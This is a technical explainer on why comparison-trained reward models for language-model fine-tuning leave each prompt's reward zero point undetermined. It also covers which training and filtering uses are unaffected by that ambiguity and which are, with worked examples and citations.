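# What the zero point of a learned preference reward means

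## What comparisons between answers leave undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Companies and researchers train reward models on human judgements so that the reward reflects which responses people prefer. They then use the reward to train a language model or to choose among its responses. The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar observe in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) that this is often easier than giving either response an absolute score.

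Comparisons between answers to the same prompt show how much better one answer is than another, but they don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and its position can differ for every prompt. Reading a score of 0 as "neutral", or a 3 on one prompt as better than a 2 on another, therefore requires information that the comparisons don't provide.

Each item of training data is a preference pair: a prompt, the response that the rater chose and the response that the rater rejected. Researchers call the language model under training the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It usually begins as a copy of a starting model (often called the SFT model, for supervised fine-tuning), a pretrained network that its developers have fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are example answers that people wrote or chose. KL-regularised training changes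 the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty proportional to its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt without changing the policy and returns the one with the highest reward.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all of this rests on a statistical model from 1952 that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry devised for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Applied to language models, it treats the two responses as the players and the rater's choice as the result. The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ on prompt x depends on the difference between their rewards:

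```
P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all preference pairs.

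Now pick any number for each prompt, write it C(x), and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. The new reward is r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Its predictions are:

```
P′(y₁ beats y₂ | x)
  = σ( r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) )
  = σ( [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] )
  = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + C(x) − C(x) )
  = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )
  = P(y₁ beats y₂ | x)
```

Adding an offset C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the training loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and C(x) cancels in each difference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason. Each reward model belongs to a family of models that fit the data equally well. Comparisons from more raters do not shrink the family, because C(x) cancels in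 those too. Training on labels for single responses, such as whether an answer is toxic, does not have this problem.

### A scale, a constant and an offset

For example, a reward model might give three responses to prompt A scores of 4, 3 and 2, and three responses to prompt B scores of 2, 0 and −2. The table shows the results of three different changes to these scores.

| | Raw reward | Everything doubled | 10 added to everything | 10 added to B only |
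|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| A2 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| A3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B3 | −2 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| Predicted chance that A1 beats A2 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted chance that B1 beats B2 | 88% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Higher reward, A1 or B1 | A1 | A1 | A1 | B1 |

The last column reverses the order between the prompts. In the raw scores, no response to B scores above any response to A (A3 and B1 tie at 2). After the shift, B's worst response scores 8 and A's best scores 4. The predicted preferences between responses to the same prompt are unchanged, so no number of a rater's choices within A and within B could provide evidence for the first column over the last.

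Doubling every reward does change the predictions. If raters pick A1 over A2 73% of the time, the reward difference that fits is 1. Doubling it to 2 predicts 88%, which fits worse, so training will pull the difference back towards 1. The data therefore determine the scale of the rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show how the model follows from assuming that each rater perceives a response's value with some random error. The scale of the rewards depends on the size of that error. A difference of 1 means that raters agree 73% of the time, so a large gap in quality that raters judge erratically can produce a smaller reward difference than a small gap that everybody notices.

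The exception is when one response always wins, because the fit then keeps improving as the difference in reward grows, and no finite difference is best. Pukdee and colleagues prove a version of this for preference pairs that come from ranking N sampled responses with a perfectly consistent judge. In practice, the scale then depends on the limits of the network or on when training stops.

Adding 10 to every score does less harm than adding a different offset for each prompt. It moves the zero, which matters to anyone who interprets the sign of a score, but it keeps all six responses in order. People often confuse this global constant with the per-prompt offset, and the usual wording encourages the confusion. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. That is correct, but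 readers can easily conclude that only one constant is undetermined, when there is a separate one for each prompt.

This confusion matters in practice because subtracting the overall mean fixes a global constant but not a separate offset for each prompt. In the example, the six raw scores average 1.5, and subtracting that gives A 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and B 0.5, −1.5 and −3.5. The scores in the last column of the table average 6.5, and subtracting that gives A −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5, and B 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5. Both sets now have a mean of zero, but A's answers score higher on average in the first and B's in the second. Requiring a mean of zero gives only one equation, while a dataset with a thousand prompts has at least a thousand unknown offsets. Pukdee and colleagues impose this kind of normalisation, and their theorems about the learned reward still include a separate free constant for each prompt.

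### Responses that no chain of comparisons links

Comparisons leave at least one constant per prompt undetermined, and sometimes more. Suppose a prompt has four responses, and raters compared only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Adding 10 to the rewards of the third and fourth changes neither difference, so the fit is just as good, even though the third may have moved from far below the first to far above it. This prompt therefore has two free constants, one for each pair.

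In general, if each response is drawn as a point and each comparison as a line between two points, responses connected by a path of lines share one constant, and each separate cluster has its own. In the running example, comparing A1 with A2 and A2 with A3 connects all three, because the difference between A1 and A3 is the sum of the other two differences. Connecting n responses takes at least n − 1 comparisons. If raters never compared A3 with anything, nothing in A's data would support its score of 2.

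Sun and colleagues point out that a typical preference dataset compares each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models. About 130 models were compared there more than 1.7 million times, and each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. If a prompt has two responses, one comparison is enough to link them, but if it has four responses compared in two disjoint pairs, nothing links one pair to the other.

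Links can also be weak. When the chosen response is the best of N samples, a larger N moves the chosen responses towards the top of the range, and Pukdee and colleagues show that comparisons involving middling responses then become rare. The constants still have definite values in principle, but there is little data to estimate them from.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would connect A and B and determine the difference between their offsets. Almost nobody collects such comparisons, though Sun and colleagues argue for it.

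### Where a network's raw zero comes from

A trained reward model returns definite numbers, so something must determine the offsets. The model is usually a language model with a small linear layer, called the head, on top. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The head then computes the reward as w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a single number called the bias.

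Training on preference pairs does not adjust the reward model's bias, b, which seems like the natural parameter to set the zero point. The bias is added to both rewards in every pair and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so its gradient is exactly zero. In reward-model code from the GitHub account vwxyzjn, b starts at 0, and the training loss does not change it.

The level must then come from w·h. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) initialize w randomly, as is common practice. The level of each prompt's scores before training therefore depends on the random seed.

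Training then moves the levels as a side effect. A step on one preference pair changes w in the direction h(chosen) − h(rejected), because that widens the gap between the two responses' scores. The same w scores every response, so a step on a pair from prompt B also shifts the scores on prompt A. A's responses all follow the same prompt, so their hidden states have much in common and their scores partly move together. Comparisons on B can therefore raise or lower A's scores as a group. Training also adjusts the language model underneath the head, which can shift scores on other prompts in the same way.

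The offsets carry some information. Sun and colleagues treat the reward as one function of a numerical description of the prompt and response together. Suppose, for simplicity, that this function is linear and that responses with factual errors lose comparisons on many prompts. The network learns a negative weight for errors, so if all the responses to a prompt contain errors, they will all get low scores, which is sensible. But the comparisons never determine the weight of a feature of the prompt alone, such as whether the question is about medicine, because that feature is the same for both responses in every pair and drops out of the difference between their rewards. Raw reward levels mix the two kinds of contribution, and held-out comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot separate them.

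Some developers add a term to the training objective to set the reward level. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models, for instance by taking the median of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They therefore added a small penalty on the square of r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected) for every preference pair. *Reward Trainer*, in the documentation of the widely used training library TRL, describes a similar option, with a coefficient that encourages rewards to average zero.

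In the running example, if raters compared every pair of responses once, the offset that minimises the penalty makes each prompt's responses average zero. A's scores drop by 3, to 1, 0 and −1. B's already average zero and stay at 2, 0 and −2. (The penalty also shrinks the differences between scores, but only negligibly if its coefficient is small.) A1 used to lead B1 by 4 to 2 and now trails it by 1 to 2, although the answers are the same. Zero now means "as good as the average response that happened to be sampled and compared on this prompt", so the same answer would have scored higher if the other samples had been worse.

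Without such a penalty, the level also depends on when training stops. Huang and colleagues made one pass through 92,858 preference pairs. They describe the training loss and accuracy as stable, but note elsewhere that the rewards of the chosen responses fluctuated. Some of that fluctuation must be ordinary variation between batches of data. But changing the offsets does not change the loss, so minimizing the loss does not correct a level that drifts.

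### How far the level moved between training runs

Huang and colleagues also measured how much all this matters, which is rarely done. They set out to reproduce the experiment behind OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which trained language models to summarise Reddit posts using human judgements of their summaries. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size four times with different random seeds. The ± figures below are standard deviations across the four seeds.

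| Model size | Mean reward | Spread of rewards within a model | Accuracy on validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 0.628 ± 0.002 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 0.669 ± 0.003 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 0.689 ± 0.004 |

Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the response the rater chose has the higher reward. The four runs at each model size have nearly the same accuracy, but their mean rewards differ widely. At 2.8B, the mean varied by 2.39 from seed to seed, while the standard deviation of rewards within one model was 1.36. Changing the seed therefore shifted the rewards by more than the typical difference between a middling summary and a good one.

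The spread column shows the scale of the rewards separately from their level. The spread barely changes between seeds, as the theory predicts for a quantity that the data determine. At 2.8B, the highest and lowest rewards varied by 2.45 and 2.55, about as much as the mean, as happens when all the scores shift up or down by the same amount.

After training, Huang and colleagues normalised the rewards by subtracting a constant so that the human-written reference summaries average zero, following OpenAI's procedure. They do not state whether the means in the table come from before or after that step, but almost certainly they come from before. Otherwise, the mean of 4.78 at 6.9B would put the average validation summary two and a half standard deviations above the average human one. The paper's individual examples look nothing like that. On two posts, a 6.9B reward model gave the human summaries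 −1.66 and 1.34, either side of zero as one would expect after normalisation, and gave the starting model's summaries −3.42 and −3.99. The variation in the table is therefore best read as variation in the zero point before normalisation.

Normalising would have removed most of the offset, but it subtracts one number for the whole dataset, so it cannot correct offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. The size of those differences can't be determined from the published means, because the overall average is the same whether every prompt shifted by 2 or half of them shifted by 4. Anyone with two seeds of the same reward model can measure the differences by subtracting each model's overall mean, then comparing the two models' average scores for each prompt's responses. The usual diagnostics can't detect them, because loss, accuracy and the calibration curve (which plots accuracy against the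 difference in reward) depend only on differences within a prompt. Adding 10 to every score for half the prompts would not change any of the three.

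## Checking whether a use depends on the zero point

Many uses of a reward model don't depend on the per-prompt offsets. You can test a particular use by adding a different arbitrary constant to the rewards for each prompt and running the use again. If the output stays the same, the zero point doesn't matter for that use. If the output changes, it depends partly on numbers that the comparisons didn't determine, and someone has to fix the zero by other means first.

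The numbers added to the rewards have to differ between prompts. Adding the same number to every reward leaves a ranking across prompts unchanged, but adding a different number for each prompt can change it.

For a filter or a ranking, the test takes a few lines of code. For a training method, it would take a second training run, and random sampling makes two runs differ anyway, so algebra is the better way to check.

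### The general condition

The shift test is a special case of a condition from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat both the source of the data and the intended use as functions of the reward:

```
f(R) = the data that raters whose true reward is R would produce
g(R) = the output that someone wants to compute from R

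f is sufficient for g if, for all R₁ and R₂,
    f(R₁) = f(R₂)  implies  g(R₁) = g(R₂)
```

With unlimited data, a learning algorithm will find a reward that reproduces the data, but its choice among the rewards that do so is arbitrary. This is harmless if all of those rewards lead to the same output.

When raters only compare responses to the same prompt, f(R) is the list of all their choice probabilities. Adding an offset to each prompt's rewards leaves this list unchanged. No other change to the rewards does, because each probability corresponds to exactly one reward difference. The shift test therefore covers every ambiguity the data leave in the reward, provided that the Bradley-Terry model is right, the data are plentiful and comparisons link all the responses to a prompt.

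Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an unambiguous output is unambiguous. Once a program has subtracted each prompt's mean from its rewards, every later step that uses only the centred numbers will therefore pass without a separate check.

The theorems concern trajectories, which are complete sequences of an agent's states and actions. If raters compare trajectories from different starting states, the rewards are still free to shift by one constant shared across all trajectories. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so this case corresponds to comparisons across prompts, which almost nobody collects. If raters also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, the constant is no longer free. An empty fragment has a total reward of exactly zero, so comparing another fragment with it shows whether that fragment's total reward is positive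 or negative.

### Selection, KL-regularised training and DPO

Best-of-N sampling passes the test. All N candidates answer the same prompt, so they all get the same offset and their order stays the same:

```
argmax over i of [ r(x, yᵢ) + C(x) ]  =  argmax over i of r(x, yᵢ)
```

B1 wins with scores of 2, 0 and −2, and adding 10 to each score, which gives 12, 10 and 8, doesn't change that. The winner's score fails the check because it depends on the zero point, so a developer who records it as a measure of quality will record 2 in the first case and 12 in the second.

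KL-regularised training also passes, though the reason is less obvious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known formula for the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Write π₀ for the starting model:

```
π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ over y of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )
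```

Each response's starting probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the rewards multiplies every term by exp(C(x)/β), including every term inside Z(x), so the factor cancels:

```
  π₀(y|x) · exp( [r(x,y) + C(x)]/β ) / Σ π₀(y|x) · exp( [r(x,y) + C(x)]/β )
= exp(C(x)/β) · π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / [ exp(C(x)/β) · Z(x) ]
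= π*(y|x)
```

Suppose prompt B's three responses are the only possible ones, the starting model gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and β is 2.

| | Starting probability | Weight, raw rewards | Weight, 10 added to B | Probability after training, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 20% | 0.54 | 80.7 | 47% |
| B2 | 50% | 0.50 | 74.2 | 43% |
| B3 | 30% | 0.11 | 16.4 | 10% |
| Z | | 1.15 | 171.3 | |

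Adding the offsets changes the training objective by the average of C(x) over the training prompts. This average is the same for every policy, provided the policy doesn't influence which prompts it is given, so the best policy stays the best. The result therefore doesn't depend on the formula's assumption that the policy can take any distribution for each prompt, which a real network can't quite do.

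Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives the reward in terms of the policy:

```
r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a per-prompt offset. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model makes it cancel, and the loss for one preference pair is:

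```
−log σ( β · log( π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ) − β · log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) )
```

The loss contains no offset, but DPO's implicit reward does have a definite zero. That reward is β·log(π/π₀), which is 0 for a response exactly as probable as it was in the starting model. For prompt B, the implicit rewards are 1.71, −0.29 and −2.29, with or without the extra 10.

This convention gives the level of a DPO reward a meaning that the level of an ordinary reward model's reward lacks. When Huang and colleagues trained DPO models, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected summaries generally fell, which means that even the chosen ones were becoming less probable. The DPO loss on a pair does not prevent this, because it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards.

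### Policy gradients and baselines

Developers usually carry out KL-regularised training with a policy gradient method. The simplest, REINFORCE, samples a response and changes the parameters in the direction that raises the response's log-probability, multiplied by its reward. (The gradient of the log-probability is called the score in statistics; it has nothing to do with the reward model's score.) An offset adds nothing to the average update, because probabilities always sum to 1:

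```
  Σ over y of π(y|x) · C(x) · ∇log π(y|x)
= C(x) · Σ over y of ∇π(y|x)
= C(x) · ∇1
= 0
```

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, but it can add noise to individual updates. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and −1. One parameter θ controls the choice, with π(first) = σ(θ), so the gradients of the log-probabilities are 0.5 and −0.5. The update is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if the policy samples the first response and −1 × −0.5 = 0.5 if it samples the second, so every sample gives the average update. If we add 10 to both rewards, the updates become 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and 9 × −0.5 = −4.5. Their average is still 0.5, but half the samples now push θ in the wrong direction.

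Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. If the baseline is the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt, the offset cancels exactly in every batch:

```
[ r(x,yᵢ) + C(x) ] − mean over j of [ r(x,yⱼ) + C(x) ]  =  r(x,yᵢ) − mean over j of r(x,yⱼ)
```

Several popular algorithms do this. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean of the other responses in the group, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of group relative policy optimization, subtracts the mean of the whole group. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the resulting updates differ only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) instead trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network has to learn each prompt's offset. Rafailov and colleagues note that this can be difficult and that some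 earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) shows that the baseline that reduces noise most is, in general, a weighted average of the rewards, with each response weighted by the squared length of its score vector. The expected reward for the prompt, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives as the optimum, is optimal only in a special case. Han and Hu point out that longer responses tend to have larger score vectors and that response length tends to correlate with reward, so the plain mean may be far from optimal. Adding C(x) to the rewards raises all of these averages by C(x), so the choice between them does not affect the test.

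Some implementations subtract the mean of a whole batch of prompts instead. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that, with rewards normalised over a batch, training lowers the probability of any sampled response whose normalised reward is below zero. With 10 added to B in the running example, training pushes all of A's answers down and all of B's up. These pushes add noise to training, though they average out over many samples.

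Dividing by the batch's standard deviation is worse. The shift raises the standard deviation of the six scores from 2.0 to 3.7. If a program divides by this number and then subtracts a KL penalty of fixed strength, the shift nearly halves the reward relative to the penalty. The policy will then settle closer to the starting model, so this use fails the test. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt's responses avoids the problem, because adding the same offset to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change their standard deviation.

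The spread of rewards within a prompt also limits how fast a policy can learn. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread by the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly drawn responses, so any offset shared by the responses cancels. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the variance shrinks, doubling when the variance falls to an eighth. A high average reward on a prompt therefore doesn't mean that the policy can learn much from it.

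Subtracting a per-prompt mean causes a problem when the rewards have a meaningful zero. *CoRPO* (2025) discusses graded rewards for correctness, where a wrong answer can get a positive centred score by scoring above its group's mean. If the pass mark is 5 and a group's answers score 1, 2 and 3, training on centred scores raises the probability of the answer that scored 3, even though it failed. An ordinary preference reward has no pass mark, but if someone fixes a zero for it, training on centred scores will discard that zero.

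### Data from another policy

The cancellation in REINFORCE assumes that the responses came from the policy being trained. In practice, they often come from a slightly older copy of it. Han and Hu note that even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that trains the network can compute different token probabilities.

The textbook correction multiplies each update by an importance ratio, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. With exact ratios, an offset still doesn't change the average update. But the ratio for a long response is a product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios and can become very large, so developers cap or clip it. Han and Hu show that an offset then changes the average update.

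The two-response example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that the current policy still gives each response 50%, but that the data come from a policy that gave the first 10% and the second 90%. The exact ratios are 5 and 0.56. Cap them at 2. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average update is:

```
0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.5  +  0.9 × 0.56 × (−1) × (−0.5)  =  0.10 + 0.25  =  0.35
```

This is smaller than the true gradient of 0.5 but has the right sign. Adding 10 to both rewards gives:

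```
0.1 × 2 × 11 × 0.5  +  0.9 × 0.56 × 9 × (−0.5)  =  1.10 − 2.25  =  −1.15
```

Training now lowers the probability of the better response. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains the direction of the error. A negative baseline has the same effect as raising every reward. When ratios are capped, it discourages the policy from making any response more probable than the cap times its probability in the data. A positive baseline does the opposite and makes the policy more deterministic.

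Subtracting the mean reward of the prompt's sampled responses makes the update independent of the zero point again. In the example, the average update is then proportional to 0.23 with or without the extra 10. Many implementations apply a separate ratio to each token instead of one ratio to the whole response. Subtracting the mean removes the offset there too, but Han and Hu prove that clipping then generally leaves a different bias. They correct it by also subtracting the average score vector at each token.

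Other methods leave out the ratios. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) analyses updates that rely on a KL penalty and a group-mean baseline. It shows that setting the baseline below the mean by a constant δ adds a term to the update, equal to δ times the gradient for imitating the data. Adding an offset C(x) to the reward while keeping the baseline fixed has the same effect. The policy is trained to copy the old responses on prompts with high offsets and to avoid them on prompts with low offsets, whether the responses were good or bad.

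A small deliberate shift can be useful. Cao and colleagues show that it makes training pessimistic about responses that are rare in the data. This lets them guarantee good performance relative to any policy that the data cover well, without needing data that cover every possible policy. In their theorem, the shift is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. They choose the shift and apply it on top of a baseline that has already removed the offset.

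### Uses that fail

The following uses all change when 10 is added to B's rewards.

- A global threshold, such as showing users only answers that score above 3, accepts A1 alone before the shift and all of B's answers as well after it.
- A ranking across prompts, such as keeping the best third of a dataset for fine-tuning, keeps A1 and A2 before the shift and B1 and B2 after it.
- A nonlinear transformation changes the sizes of differences within a prompt, so that taking the log-sigmoid of each reward leaves a gap of 0.57 between B1 and B2 before the shift and less than 0.0001 after it.
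- A minimum or median over several reward models can come from a different model when one model's offset changes, which can reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt.
- A constraint, such as requiring an average reward of at least 0 for harmlessness, becomes easier or harder to satisfy as the offsets change.
- An option with a fixed score, such as abstaining for a reward of 0, beats B3 before the shift and loses to it after.

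Taking the mean over several reward models passes, since the models' offsets just average into another per-prompt offset.

The list includes some of the most natural uses of a number called a reward, and developers can easily build one of them into a training method that otherwise passes the check, as two cases show.

### Episodes of different lengths

In robotics and games, a reward function usually gives a number at every step, and an agent tries to maximise the total. Raters watch two short segments of behaviour and choose the better one, and the usual model of their choices applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the segments' total rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that this model can fail to identify the right behaviour, even with unlimited data, if episodes can vary in length.

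Consider an agent that has to reach a goal and gets −1 for each step on the way. A 3-step route earns −3 and a 10-step route earns −10, so the agent should take the short one. Now add 2 to the reward for every step:

| | Reward of −1 a step | Reward of +1 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 3-step route | −3 | 3 |
| 10-step route | −10 | 10 |
| Better route | 3 steps | 10 steps |
| Any two 2-step segments before the goal | −2 and −2 | 2 and 2 |
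| Predicted preference between those segments | 50% | 50% |

The best policy under the second reward is to wander around and never reach the goal. Yet if raters only compare segments of equal length, as Knox and colleagues assume, we can't tell from their choices which of the two rewards is right. Adding c to each step adds c × length to both totals, so the difference between them stays the same. Comparing the complete routes would distinguish the two rewards, because raters would prefer the short route 99.9% of the time under the first and 0.1% under the second. Skalse and colleagues obtain their stronger result by allowing comparisons between fragments of different lengths, and they leave the effect of length limits to future work.

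The constant matters because reaching the goal ends the episode, and every step after that earns exactly 0 even when 2 is added to the learned rewards. Ending the episode is therefore an option with a fixed score. If all episodes lasted 10 steps and the extra 2 also applied to the steps after the goal, the short route would earn 3 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 17 and the long one 10. The short route would win by 7, as it did originally. Knox and colleagues suggest that the constant's effect when episode lengths vary may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

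This matters in practice too. In the paper's tests on small grid worlds where episodes could end early, the usual model did catastrophically badly without a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences. The paper proposes a different model, in which raters prefer the segment that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Adding a constant to each step's reward can change which behaviour is best, and so change the preferences this model predicts, which means preference data can rule the constant out. The model assumes that raters can recognise good behaviour.

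Standard reward models for language avoid the problem because they give one number to the whole response. A 20-word answer and a 500-word answer to the same prompt each get C(x) once. The problem returns if a developer adds up a learned reward for each token, or for each turn of a conversation that the policy can prolong. The reward models that Huang and colleagues trained produce a number at every token, and the numbers before the last token are almost always negative. In one example they range from about −7 to 0.24, while the final number is 0.65. Training uses only the final number. Summing them all would heavily penalise long answers without any basis in the raters' preferences.

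### A fixed score for unfinished summaries

The reward comes from the special token that ends the text, so a summary that reaches the length limit without that token has no defined reward. Huang and colleagues give such summaries a reward of −1 to teach the policy to finish within the limit, which was 53 tokens in their case. They suspect that OpenAI did the same in the project they were reproducing.

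How severe a reward of −1 is for an unfinished summary depends on where zero lies. On the raw scale of the 6.9B reward models, −1 would be three standard deviations below an average summary. At 2.8B, where the level varied most between random seeds, a seed one standard deviation below the mean would give the average summary −1.46. An unfinished summary would then earn more than a typical finished one.

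Once Huang and colleagues have normalised the rewards, −1 means one point worse than the average human-written summary, whatever the seed. Individual prompts can still be far from that average. On one Reddit post, about a man with feelings for a friend, the 6.9B reward model gave these rewards:

| Summary | Reward |
|---|---|
| Policy after PPO training | 2.87 |
| *Any unfinished summary* | *−1* |
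| Human-written reference | −1.66 |
| Starting model | −3.42 |

The starting model's summary was complete and sensible, but it scored 2.4 points below the reward for not finishing. A gap of that size between two real summaries would predict that raters prefer the higher-scoring one 92% of the time. On this post, a policy that had just begun training would get a higher reward by writing until it hit the length limit.

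The trained policies learned to finish their summaries, so the fixed score worked overall. Presumably the posts where −1 was a penalty outweighed the others, and the policy's finished summaries soon scored well above −1, as the PPO summary does here. The danger is greatest early in training and on prompts with low offsets.

Subtracting a per-prompt mean doesn't help, because the offset affects only the finished responses. Suppose a group for prompt B contains B1, B2 and an unfinished response, with rewards of 2, 0 and −1. Subtracting the mean gives 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, so training pushes the unfinished response down hardest. If B's offset were 10 lower, the rewards would be −8, −10 and −1, and subtracting the mean would give −1.67, −3.67 and 5.33. Training would then push the unfinished response up and both finished ones down. A penalty set relative to the same prompt's rewards, such as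 one point below the worst finished response in the group, would pass the test.

### Verdicts by use

In the table, a use passes if adding an arbitrary constant to each prompt's rewards leaves its output unchanged.

| Use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | Passes | All candidates get the same offset |
| Reward difference between two responses to one prompt | Passes | The offset cancels |
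| Optimum of KL-regularised training | Passes | The offset cancels against Z(x) |
| DPO | Passes | The loss contains no offset |
| Policy gradient with a per-prompt mean subtracted | Passes | The offset cancels in every batch |
| Policy gradient with a fixed baseline, responses from the current policy | Passes on average | The offset adds noise |
| Policy gradient with a fixed baseline, responses from another policy, ratios capped or left out | Fails | The offset changes the average update |
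| Dividing rewards by a batch-wide standard deviation before a fixed KL penalty | Fails | Offsets change the strength of the penalty |
| Difference in average reward between two policies on the same prompts | Passes | Both averages contain the same offsets |
| Mean over several reward models | Passes | The offsets average into one per prompt |
| Minimum or median over several reward models | Fails | Offsets affect which model's score counts |
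| Global threshold | Fails | Offsets affect which prompts clear it |
| Ranking across prompts | Fails | Each prompt has its own offset |
| Training on a nonlinear transformation of raw rewards | Fails | Gaps within a prompt change size |
| Constraint on an average reward | Fails | The limit has a fixed value and the rewards don't |
| Fixed score for abstaining or for unfinished output | Fails | The offset affects only the other responses |
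| Sum of learned rewards over episodes of varying length | Fails | Longer episodes collect the constant more often |

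## Setting zero by demonstrations or by a model's own answers

Thresholds, fixed penalties and comparisons across prompts all need a zero that comparisons between answers don't supply. The usual remedy is to choose something that ought to score zero, called the reference point, and subtract its reward from the others. When the reference point belongs to the same prompt, the result is a centred score:

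```
centred score = r(x, y) − r_ref(x)
```

Centring cancels the per-prompt offset, so centred scores pass the shift test. Their meaning depends on the reference point. The table applies five reference points to prompt B, where the responses have raw rewards of 2, 0 and −2 and the starting model gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Suppose a person has also answered B, and the reward model gives this answer 0.5.

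| Reference point for B | Its raw reward | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's answer | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Average answer of the starting model | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 85th percentile of the starting model's answers | 1.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −3.25 |
| Zero of DPO's implicit reward, with β = 2 | 0.29 | 1.71 | −0.29 | −2.29 |
| Midpoint between B2 and B3 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

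B2 scores above zero in two rows and below it in three, though it is the same answer throughout.

### One constant for the whole dataset

OpenAI's early work subtracted the same number from every reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers shifted the trained reward model so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used answers written by their paid labellers to set the zero for InstructGPT, adding "a bias so that the labeler demonstrations achieve a mean score of 0".

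```
m = average of r(xᵢ, dᵢ) over all demonstrations dᵢ
shifted reward = r(x, y) − m
```

This takes one pass of the reward model over each demonstration. Huang and colleagues put the result into the bias of the reward head, the parameter that training on preference pairs does not change. With their roughly 117,000 demonstrations, the sampling error in m is below 0.01.

But a bias is a single number, and like any overall mean it removes only the average offset, C̄:

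```
[ r(x,y) + C(x) ] − [ m + C̄ ]  =  r(x,y) − m + [ C(x) − C̄ ]
```

Suppose a person's answer to A gets 3.5 and a person's answer to B gets 0.5, so m is 2. Adding 10 to B's rewards raises m to 7.

| | One mean subtracted | One mean subtracted, after adding 10 to B | Each prompt's own demonstration subtracted, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 1 | −4 | −0.5 |
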